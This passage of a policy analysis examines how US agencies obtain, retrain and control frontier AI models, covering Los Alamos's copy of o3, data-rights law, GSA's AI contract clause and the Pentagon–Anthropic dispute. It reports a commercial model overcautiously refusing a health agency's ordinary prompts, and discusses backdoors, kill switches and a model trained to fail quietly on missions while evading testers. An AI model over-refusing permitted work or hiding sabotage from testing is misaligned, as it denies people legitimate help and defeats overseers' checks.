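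In August 2026, however, Los Alamos National Laboratory's government affairs office was circulating *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), a factsheet that calls for sustained investment. The promised benefits include "frontier-class AI models" built with the laboratory's experimental data, including data from weapons tests. The factsheet doesn't establish whether the laboratory was free to retrain o3, since it might have wanted a newer or larger model anyway. But 15 months after the briefcases arrived, Los Alamos was still presenting a frontier-class model trained on its own data as something to be paid for in future.

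OpenAI has kept some influence over how the laboratories use the model. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, with advice from its researchers who hold security clearances. OpenAI cannot monitor a closed machine from outside, so the review presumably depends on the laboratories describing their projects. If they stopped, OpenAI could refuse to supply the next model, but it would have trouble preventing them from using the one already installed.

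On this evidence, Los Alamos has secure custody of a working model, which is more than Pentagon staff get from a cloud service. The evidence does not prove that Los Alamos possesses the model.

### Weights that anyone can download

An agency that wants to be sure it can copy, inspect and retrain a model can download one. In August 2025, the same month Los Alamos announced that o3 was running on its classified network, OpenAI published the weights of two smaller reasoning models, called gpt-oss, under a licence that lets anyone modify them. Los Alamos may not have the same rights over o3.

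An agency that holds the weights chooses the machines, installs its own updates and keeps the model even if the developer changes its mind about supplying it. It also has to size the hardware, connect the model to its databases and find out why it fails. Google uses this burden as a selling point for Gemini. According to Google Cloud, organisations that had to keep their data on their premises used to have only open-source models and tools, and in most cases had to put the software and hardware together themselves. Google has a product to sell, but the description is fair.

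An agency that pays Google to run a model gets a working system sooner, but its own staff don't get practice running it. They can get that practice with an open-weight model, though it will be somewhat behind the best closed ones.

### What changes in a government version

Labels such as "Gov", "Mil" and "for Government" can mean that a model has been retrained, that it runs in a different place, or both. Claude Gov is a retrained model: *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, a blog post on the court case, summarises Ramasamy's sworn statement that Anthropic fine-tuned a version of Claude called Sonnet for the classified environment. An ordinary model may refuse to process a document marked Top Secret because, if a member of the public pastes one into a chatbot, it has probably been leaked, but intelligence analysts work with such documents routinely.

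Anthropic says Claude Gov refuses less often when it handles classified material and is better at understanding intelligence and defence documents. It also says the model is more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and better at interpreting cybersecurity data. Anthropic gives no test scores, so outsiders can't tell how large these improvements are.

Fine-tuning leaves most of a model's ability unchanged. Claude Gov's knowledge of grammar, chemistry and programming comes almost entirely from the long first stage of training, which also produces the commercial models. A few weeks of extra training can stop a model from rejecting a document with classification markings or teach it the layout of an intelligence report, but is much less likely to turn a weak reasoner into a strong one. The government version therefore has most of the commercial model's weaknesses,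 and Anthropic has to adapt each new generation again to keep the special features.

The features that officials have described for ChatGPT Mil would all work with an unchanged model, although TechRadar calls ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government custom variants. In a press release that Vincent quotes, the Pentagon promises "a familiar commercial experience" built on chat, files, projects and custom GPTs. A custom GPT is a saved set of instructions and documents that staff can reuse for repetitive tasks such as filling in travel forms, and making one doesn't alter the weights.

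These differences affect what an agency can take to another supplier. Staff can paste the instructions from a custom GPT into Gemini and expect them to work after some adjustment. They can't transfer Claude Gov's fine-tuning this way, because it consists of small changes to one model's weights that would be meaningless in a model with a different design. But if the agency has kept its own examples of the problems the fine-tuning addressed, such as wrongly refused requests or misread dialect phrases, it can give them to the next supplier and ask for the same improvements.

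### How far a held model falls behind

The copy of o3 at Los Alamos works as well as it did in May 2025, but it soon stopped being OpenAI's newest model. Los Alamos announced in late August 2025 that Venado was running "OpenAI’s latest o3 reasoning model", three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. Vox's April 2026 report mentioned no delivery to Los Alamos after o3, and by that June OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6.

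A model's age matters less when it can use information that newer models can't. A new version of ChatGPT on the public internet has no access to secret test data, so a weapons scientist may get more from o3 on the classified network. The new model would be more useful still on that network, but getting it there takes time.

The Pentagon has tried to limit the delay. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set a target of fielding the latest models within 30 days of their public release. ChatGPT took much longer to reach GenAI.mil. When the platform opened with Gemini in December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. In mid-June, Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* that ChatGPT would arrive in early July, but that date also slipped. It arrived on 31 August, almost nine months after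 the platform opened. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, describes months of security testing before the launch.

A fairer test of the 30-day target than that case alone will be how soon new versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok appear on GenAI.mil after their public release. Before admitting a new supplier, the Pentagon has to examine a whole service, including where it runs and how it handles data. Replacing a model with its successor inside an approved service should be quicker.

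Model updates tend to take longer to arrive the further a government keeps a model from its supplier. A new Claude model can't enter the Pentagon's classified cloud until both Amazon and the government agree. In an air-gapped installation, each service may need its own security approval. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists the approved services, so a feature that Google adds to its public cloud won't necessarily be available to someone working with Secret data. At Los Alamos, a newer model would require another delivery. More testers and engineers could shorten these delays, but eliminating them would mean removing the checks that justify the separation.

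Measuring from public release also understates the gap between the government and the labs, which use stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Suppose a lab uses a new model for four months before releasing it, and the Pentagon fields it 30 days after release. The Pentagon has met its target, but it got the model five months after the lab's researchers, who may already be using something better.

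Some parts of government can get a model before the public does. Axios reported that in April 2026 the Trump administration was moving to deploy Anthropic's new Mythos model across the federal government while the Pentagon was defending its designation of the company in court. Texas Guardian's *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review* reports that in June OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their latest models after cybersecurity reviews by the administration. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that gives selected companies the most advanced models before public release.

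Early access of this kind can put an agency months ahead of ordinary customers, but the agency keeps nothing if the supplier or the White House ends that access. The Pentagon's target also has a gap, because its 30 days start at public release and so never begin if a lab offers its best model only to selected partners.

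## Legal rights to copy, retrain and keep a model

Los Alamos has o3 on its own supercomputer, but whether its staff may retrain the model depends on an unpublished agreement with OpenAI. A government can have the computer, the model file and capable engineers but still lack permission to change the model or hire another firm to change it. The Pentagon has had a similar problem with military hardware, often buying equipment without the right to use the designs needed to maintain it.

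### The C-17 precedent

The Air Force owned its C-17 transport aircraft and wanted to be able to do essential maintenance on them at government depots, so that it could support operations in a national emergency. For that it needed technical data, the recorded information people use to produce, maintain or operate equipment. GAO reported in July 2006 that the Air Force lacked the necessary rights to these data and that some parts suppliers had declined to provide them. Trope quotes the report at length in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an article for lawyers who advise AI companies, as background to the Pentagon's current policy.

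GAO found similar trouble with the F-22 fighter, the C-130J transport, an airborne radar aircraft and an armoured version of the Humvee. The armed services had planned to repair equipment at their own depots, find additional manufacturers or invite competing bids for spare parts, but had to change those plans. GAO traced these problems mainly to decisions officials made during the original purchase. The Pentagon has the most leverage at that stage, because once a service has bought a fleet, the manufacturer knows the service can't easily go elsewhere.

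Guidance from 2001 encouraged buyers to acquire only the intellectual property rights they absolutely needed. The Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025) replaced it in April 2025, but practice has been slower to change. In another review that September, GAO (2025) examined five weapon programmes and found that none fully met the Pentagon's requirements for planning its rights, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Struggles to Manage Weapon System IP*.

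A depot with a C-17 in its hangar still needs the manufacturer's drawings and manuals to maintain it, but an engineer with a usable copy of a model's weights can fine-tune the model without the developer's records, although the original training data and documentation would help. A government that wants to adapt a model is therefore more likely to be held back by the licence, or by not having a copy, than by missing records. Models also become outdated much faster than aircraft, so the right to maintain one for 30 years is worth little, but the right to carry adaptation work over to the next model could be worth a lot.

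### How the standard rules divide rights

The Department of Defense's *IP Strategy*, a brochure for its programme offices, describes "data rights" as shorthand for the licence rights the department acquires in the technical data and software that contractors deliver. The contractor normally keeps ownership, and the government gets a licence whose breadth depends mostly on who paid for development.

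The government ordinarily gets unlimited rights to software if public money paid for all of its development. It can copy the software, modify it and give it to anyone, including the contractor's rivals. If both sides paid, the government usually gets "government purpose rights", which let it do the same things for its own purposes, such as hiring another firm to continue the work, but not for commercial ones. If the contractor paid for everything, the government's rights are much narrower. For commercial software, the government generally accepts the same licence as other customers. The two sides can negotiate different terms in each case.

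Even a broad right to modify a program is of little use to a government if the contract doesn't oblige the firm to deliver the source code. Similarly, a buyer who wants to retrain a model has to negotiate delivery of the weights as well as permission to change them.

These rules predate frontier models, and they are awkward to apply to a model that a lab trained privately and then adapted with government data. They are easier to apply to the base weights, meaning the weights before adaptation. The lab produced those at its own expense, so it owns them and the government gets a commercial licence. The Pentagon could hardly argue that it had paid for OpenAI's model, since it had obligated only about $2 million under the company's award.

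Rights to the adapted weights are harder to assign. Suppose the Pentagon pays a lab to fine-tune its model on intelligence reports. The government paid for the change, but fine-tuning may spread that change across billions of weights that the lab produced with its own money. Both sides would then have a claim to the same file, and the lab could argue that a lightly modified commercial model is still a commercial product. If the lab also paid for the fine-tuning, to sell the result to several agencies, the government's claim would be even weaker.

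Engineers can sometimes keep an adaptation separate from the base model by storing it in a small file, called an adapter, that the computer loads alongside the model. A contract could then give the adapter to the government and leave the base model with the lab. But an adapter doesn't work without the model it was made for, so the government could use it only while it had the lab's permission to run that model.

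Prompts that officials write are the government's own work, though a supplier may add standing instructions of its own and want to keep those. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, so owning a model's outputs may mean little more than deciding who else can see and use them. Owning them could still be valuable, because with enough good answers from a frontier model, engineers can train a second model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. Labs' commercial terms commonly forbid customers to build competing models this way. An agency not bound by that ban could transfer some of a frontier model's capability to an open-weight model that it holds and can alter.

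In a standard defence contract, regulations set the government's rights where the parties have not negotiated them. The Pentagon's 2025 awards are other transaction agreements, which have no such default. Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* reports that a November 2025 manual, which replaced procedures from 1993, advises officials on what to ask for in both these agreements and standard contracts. But if a lab refuses a request for its weights, officials have no regulatory minimum to fall back on.

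### The Pentagon's guidance on AI programmes

In August 2025, a month after the last three awards, the Pentagon published *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*, a fifteen-page supplement to its guidebook. In it, the Pentagon asks officials to identify early which rights a programme will need over its whole life. The possible objectives, as Trope quotes them, include "sustainment without contractor dependence or vendor lock", retraining models on new data, letting government staff or outside partners modify a system, and transferring it to other government platforms or to allies. They also include protecting technology that firms developed privately and balancing the cost of rights against their value, so contracting officers cannot simply demand every right.

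Pentagon guidance classes the weights and other settings of a trained model as "model data". According to the guidance, these data determine whether anyone can maintain and retrain a model or modify its behaviour. They therefore correspond to the technical data that the Air Force lacked for the C-17. A programme that plans to retrain a model or move it between platforms should address how it will secure rights to the weights, the training data and the supporting documentation.

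Trope counts nine references to retraining in the fifteen pages and thinks they show what the Pentagon regards as special about AI. An aircraft carrier changes little after delivery, but a model may need retraining if it loses accuracy as the data it has to handle change, or if the military wants it for a mission that nobody foresaw.

His main criticism is that the guidance never specifies who would do the retraining. The phrase "if the program will retrain models" could refer to government engineers, the developer or another contractor, perhaps one of the developer's competitors. If the developer does the work, it never has to hand over the weights. Government engineers would need a copy of the weights, permission to change them and enough skill to do so without damaging the model. A competitor would need access to what is probably the developer's most valuable secret.

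Trope expects many officials and firms to put off the question of retraining rights. Midway through a contract, the Pentagon might then assert a right to retrain a system when the developer believed its licence ruled this out. In his example, a developer designs a system solely for aerial reconnaissance, and the military has it retrained to identify targets and justify a strike from an armed drone. Secrecy makes such a clash harder to prevent, because officials may be unable to describe their plans to a firm whose staff lack security clearances. Trope thinks that if officials demanded open-ended retraining rights, some developers would charge a large premium and others would not bid.

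Trope is advising companies, and he sometimes reads more into the text than it supports. He infers from the line about modifying a model's behaviour that the Pentagon may want to escape restrictions that a developer has negotiated. It may, but the line accurately describes what weights do, and changing behaviour also includes teaching a model to stop misreading a regional dialect. He also worries that the military could alter a model just by feeding it data. That can happen with systems that keep learning after delivery, but not with a language model whose weights stay fixed during use.

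The main criticism holds without these points. If retraining matters enough to mention nine times, contracting officers need to know that they must settle who controls it before they sign. The closest advice in the quoted passages is to explain to vendors why the government wants each right and to describe the uses it intends. A careful official following that advice would probably think to ask who controls retraining, but a hurried one could miss it.

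Buying AI as a service causes a more basic difficulty because the government receives no weights to which data rights could apply. Trope points out that the government may be unable to do anything to the model directly unless the contract lets its staff access it remotely or at the site where it runs. The guidance acknowledges only that this way of contracting "may add complexity". OpenAI's cloud-only deal of February 2026 is one such purchase.

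The "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth ordered into Pentagon AI contracts in January 2026 does not fill this gap either, because it permits the Pentagon to use a model for more purposes, not to alter it.

### A standard clause for civilian purchases

Civilian buyers have tried to settle ownership in advance. In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies in its memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) to pay attention to data portability and interoperability to avoid costly dependence on one vendor. GSA then drafted a clause for its own contracts, with a first draft in January 2026 and a second in March (Holland & Knight, 2026).

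The March version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would give the government ownership of everything its staff put into a model and everything the model produced for them. The government would also own "custom developments", including changes made to a model by training or fine-tuning it under the contract. The firm would keep its base models, but it could not use government data to train or improve any model, or reuse the custom work for anyone else, without written permission.

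That is nearly the opposite of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements, under which the labs expect to refine their frontier models with what they learn from military users. The ban protects sensitive information and stops suppliers from profiting from it. It also prevents an agency's difficult cases from improving the supplier's next model unless a contracting officer allows it.

The draft also gave the government a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. The system could not refuse work because of the supplier's discretionary policies, but GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. Presumably, a supplier would have had to switch off filters that enforced its own policies but could have kept refusals that the model had learned in training. Even at its most demanding, GSA did not ask for the power to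 change the base model.

Ownership of outputs may have been the more useful right. The draft overrode conflicting commercial terms, so an agency could have argued that a lab's ban on distillation no longer applied to outputs the government owned. The lab would surely have contested that reading.

### What contractors objected to

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June 2026 that limited the clause to large language models. The draft also added protection for trade secrets (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed a narrower licence and the preservation of contractors' intellectual property, but still wanted GSA to cut back the ownership terms (PSC, summary of comments, 2026).

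At a public listening session on 14 July, summarised by Alston & Bird (2026), speakers said that government ownership of outputs that drew on a contractor's own material could discourage investment. Some feared that the definition of custom developments would stop integrators, the firms that fit a lab's model into an agency's systems, from reusing their own tools for other customers. Others objected that the clause displaced standard commercial licences or passed obligations to the publishers of open-weight models, with whom a contractor often has no contract. A few wanted GSA to go further and let agencies see a model's full reasoning, arguing that summaries of its intermediate steps could give false assurance.

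The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) gives the clearest account of the ownership complaint. The June draft counted a model's answer as government property even if it incorporated the contractor's "background data", such as a private reference library. If a firm connected a model to an engineering database it had spent years compiling, and the model copied a table from the database into its answer to an official's question, then on a literal reading the government would own the table. The coalition also noted that the draft protected only material that existed before the contract. The standard procurement rules also protect anything a firm develops separately and at its own expense during the contract.

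These objections to the drafting were sound, and GSA's final text largely meets them without giving up ownership of what the government itself contributes. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), background data now include material a firm developed independently of the contract, and the definition of outputs excludes the underlying background data and other companies' proprietary data. Contractors now have to pass obligations on only to subcontractors that handle government data.

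The coalition's other complaint is harder to fix by redrafting. Many companies that sell AI to the government are integrators that do not own the model. They cannot promise that a lab will disclose how its model works or change its standard terms, and a clause in the integrator's contract does not bind a lab that did not sign it.

### Where the clause stands

GSA issued the final clause in late September 2026 as a class deviation, a departure from its standing regulations that works as policy until GSA rescinds it or completes formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers may choose to add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

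*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports mostly favourable reactions to the text. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the text a significant improvement on the drafts. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, also saw improvements but thought several provisions could still hamper companies that sell to the government. Palantir had earlier asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

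The clause covers purchases made through GSA, so it does not apply to the Pentagon's prototype agreements. Some of its most useful terms concern testing. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Law Zava, 2026), a blog post for private buyers, describes a right for the government to run its own automated tests on the system its staff actually use. The March draft treated these tests as government data, so a supplier could not train on them and an agency could keep using them to compare models.

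The supplier must also make reasonable efforts to let the agency try a successor before the current model is withdrawn, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. These terms give staff time to check whether the new model does their work as well, but don't let them keep the old one running. The protection is weaker if the agency bought through an integrator. When another company controls the retirement date, the contractor need only pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

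The clause is least helpful to an agency that wants to keep an adapted model. Law Zava reports that when a contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete the government's data and custom developments, including "fine-tuned model weights" and all copies and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Deletion prevents the supplier from reusing a model it trained on sensitive records, but by default it also destroys the adaptation the agency paid for. To keep the adaptation, an official must give written instructions before the contract closes, arrange for delivery of the weights, and get separate permission to keep running the base model it depends on.

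## Who decides what the models may be used for

Suppliers that let a customer run a base model usually set conditions on its use. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over two such conditions, and the dispute went to two federal courts. Their court filings are the best public evidence of how far a supplier can limit a military customer's use of its model.

A supplier can write limits into the contract, train its model to refuse certain requests, or have its own staff and software monitor what the customer does. These methods can conflict, because an overly cautious model may refuse work that its supplier is happy to support. This happened in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and the model refused some of its prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's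 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, describes the episode. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

For military users, Claude Gov refused fewer requests, and Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person's decision. But Anthropic could not see what military users typed or block a prohibited use. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitor could not interfere with the model.

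The table sets that arrangement beside the one OpenAI accepted for classified work on 27 February 2026.

| Means of control | Claude Gov, before the break | OpenAI's models, after 27 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Anthropic, through a usage policy with two firm prohibitions | Mostly the government, within the law and some published limits |
| Trained refusals | Anthropic, though the Pentagon could test and reject a version | OpenAI, though the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals |
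| Technical oversight | The Pentagon and its contractors | OpenAI, through software it runs and staff with security clearances |

The Pentagon gained wider permission and accepted more supervision.

### How the dispute unfolded

Anthropic's limits did not trouble the Pentagon at first. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and while the restrictions were in force the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting. But in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

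From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, traded emails and draft contract language. Amodei defended the prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare because he thought Claude could not yet carry it out reliably, given the consequences of a mistake. He defended the prohibition on surveillance by arguing that AI had made things possible that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

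On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Lee, Barna and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that the department now took "responsible AI" to mean models free of ideological "tuning" and of usage policies stricter than the law. The policy therefore targeted what labs train into their models as well as what they write in their contracts. Three days later Hegseth said in a speech, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

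Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He said he had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He warned that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

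Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI signed its own agreement the same day.

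The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". A day or two later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

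### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is about public accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the laws that govern surveillance and weapons, but neither has any say in Anthropic's usage policy. If a lawful operation needs the consent of a company's executives, unelected people share in military decisions. This objection would apply even if Anthropic's limits were sensible, because another company might impose worse limits, or change its limits after the military had come to rely on its model.

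Michael also gave a practical reason. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon on 4 December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. Lin read this as an offer of flexibility, which it probably was, but a commander under attack could hardly wait for Anthropic to respond. Even without exceptions, officers would have to work out what a prohibition covered. Lawyers might disagree about whether a system that shoots down incoming aircraft faster than a person can approve each shot is lethal autonomous warfare or ordinary air defence.

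Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a supplier of something the military depends on "reserv[ing] control over lawful military uses" of it. The Pentagon had some reason to worry about this. An Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about Claude's part in the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might withdraw support from missions it disliked. But Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop it.

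Anthropic's case starts from its freedom to decline a sale. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claimed only that his company did not have to supply Claude for work it believed Claude could not do safely, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges at the appeal hearing in May that if the model didn't meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it.

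One of the two prohibitions is easier to defend than the other. Whether Claude can identify a legitimate target is largely a technical question, and Anthropic knows a good deal about it, though a limit based on unreliability should end once the model becomes reliable. With surveillance, Anthropic may understand better than most legislators what a model can extract from millions of location records, but whether the government should be allowed to extract it is a political question. Anthropic has the same standing on that question as any other company or citizen, except that it has the right not to take part.

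Both principles can hold at once, because the government can decide what its armed forces do while a company decides what it sells. They conflict if the government has no other supplier. Hegseth said on 24 February that he had plenty of alternatives, so by his own account the Pentagon could have ended the relationship and bought from another company. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to do that. The designation and the ban on contractors went further and penalised Anthropic for its refusal.

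### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced three "red lines" under which the Pentagon may not use its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. The first two closely resemble limits the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026), Jake Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology writing in a personal capacity, asks why the department would accept limits from OpenAI that it had called a power grab when they came from Anthropic.

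OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning a list of existing laws and orders. One of them is Executive Order 12333, which governs much of the government's foreign intelligence work. Anthropic wanted a limit that would apply even where the law permitted surveillance. OpenAI accepted one that depends on what the law allows, which suggests the Pentagon could agree to it without giving up much.

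Laperruque doubts that the law is enough, noting that the government used authorities of this kind to collect Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade. The government also buys large sets of personal data from commercial brokers, which seems to have been the main issue in its dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI published further terms on 2 March that address such purchases, but they bar only "deliberate" tracking and say the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance. The government generally treats the collection of Americans' data in bulk purchases as incidental. US Special Operations Command, for instance, bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans, and the military could say that it had not deliberately tracked any of them.

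A second gap concerns what counts as surveillance. The government has long used the word to mean collecting data, not searching data it already holds. Under that definition, an analyst could ask a model to build profiles of Americans from a purchased database without conducting surveillance. The new terms also mention tracking and monitoring, which may cover such work, but OpenAI has not published definitions.

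One term does seem to go beyond existing law. The March additions exclude military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which presumably have many lawful uses for a language model. Laperruque calls this restriction meaningful, though he asks whether those agencies could have another part of the Pentagon run their queries and whether OpenAI intends the exclusion to last. Biddle's conclusion that the deal allows any use the government deems legal describes the surveillance clause well, but it is too broad if the exclusion holds.

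Under an "any lawful use" clause, the permitted uses depend heavily on who interprets the law, which in national security is often executive branch lawyers working in secret. Laperruque points out that the government has never published its reasons for thinking that bulk data purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, and that no independent court has ruled on the matter. The clause therefore gives control over use mainly to the branch of government that wants to use the model. Congress could narrow the permitted uses by passing a law, which would tighten every contract containing the clause without renegotiation.

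OpenAI has told its critics that its limits are more enforceable than Anthropic's were. This is plausible on the evidence before Lin, since Anthropic could enforce its limits only through its contract, while OpenAI has classifiers, cleared staff and the right to end the agreement. But a classifier cannot detect whether a judge has approved a request to match phone locations with names. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked, but OpenAI is a rival, and he wrote the memo on the day it won the business Anthropic had lost.

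The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the contract, which might settle the matter. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI may block a request or only report it, whether the Pentagon can overrule a block, or who sees the record afterwards. Those details determine how much control OpenAI has. It would have little if the Pentagon could switch the classifiers off when it disagrees with their results.

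### The request for fewer refusals

An "any lawful use" clause leaves a model's trained refusals in place. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for a drone strike, and it would still decline under a new contract.

That explains the interest in the disputed document, an update to OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement that is labelled P00003 and contains the phrase "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides and dated 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version with that label. Both sides deny that the final contract contains the phrase, and OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, told Biddle that the company had rejected it in a Pentagon draft.

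Both may well be right, because two texts can carry the same version number while negotiators revise them. The Pentagon could settle the question by releasing the final version. Its lawyer promised to release it but gave no date, and an official who had offered Biddle a full explanation stopped replying.

How alarming the request was depends on what the model would have stopped refusing. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Biddle that it probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have meant a model closer to Claude Gov, which handles classified papers that an ordinary model would reject. Biddle argues, however, that a model useful for spying or targeting would need much looser safeguards than Claude Gov's. The blacked-out section on mission models in the February agreement could describe either kind of model.

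### Whether Anthropic could alter or disable Claude

In the Pentagon's risk memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during operations, and that the model might contain backdoors. In a sworn statement on 17 March, he said it was reasonably likely that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation.

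Anthropic answered with evidence from Ramasamy, its head of public sector, that it cannot access a model once it is installed. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud companies first test with prompts that imitate real missions. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

The government never rebutted this. Michael wrote only about the risk in future updates in his next statement, a week after the first, and government lawyers later told Lin that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully read. They still feared that Anthropic might train a new version to fail quietly on missions the company disapproved of. As Lawfare summarises their position before a hearing in July, undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's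 private morality could endanger soldiers and civilians.

That fear is harder to dismiss. A test shows how a model responds to the prompts that the testers thought of, and a company that wanted to hide a behaviour could tie it to circumstances they were unlikely to try. Lin answered that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such a behaviour, that its own audit had reported no tampering, and that it could decline to install the next version. These points are fair, and they show that the Pentagon had no particular reason to suspect Anthropic, but they don't prove that testing would expose a determined saboteur at Anthropic or any other lab.

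In the appeals court, Anthropic again said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". So both courts understood how Claude works in much the same way, but Lin thought the Pentagon was safe because it could refuse an update, while the appeals court thought it was exposed because it could not refuse updates for long.

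### Why the courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. Lin, in San Francisco, heard the challenge to the designation under Section 3252, a 2010 procurement law, along with the challenge to Trump's and Hegseth's public orders. The other designation was under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which gives the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review exclusions.

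Anthropic won temporary relief from a court in California but not from one in Washington. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the 2010 law. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

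The final rulings followed the same pattern. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting.

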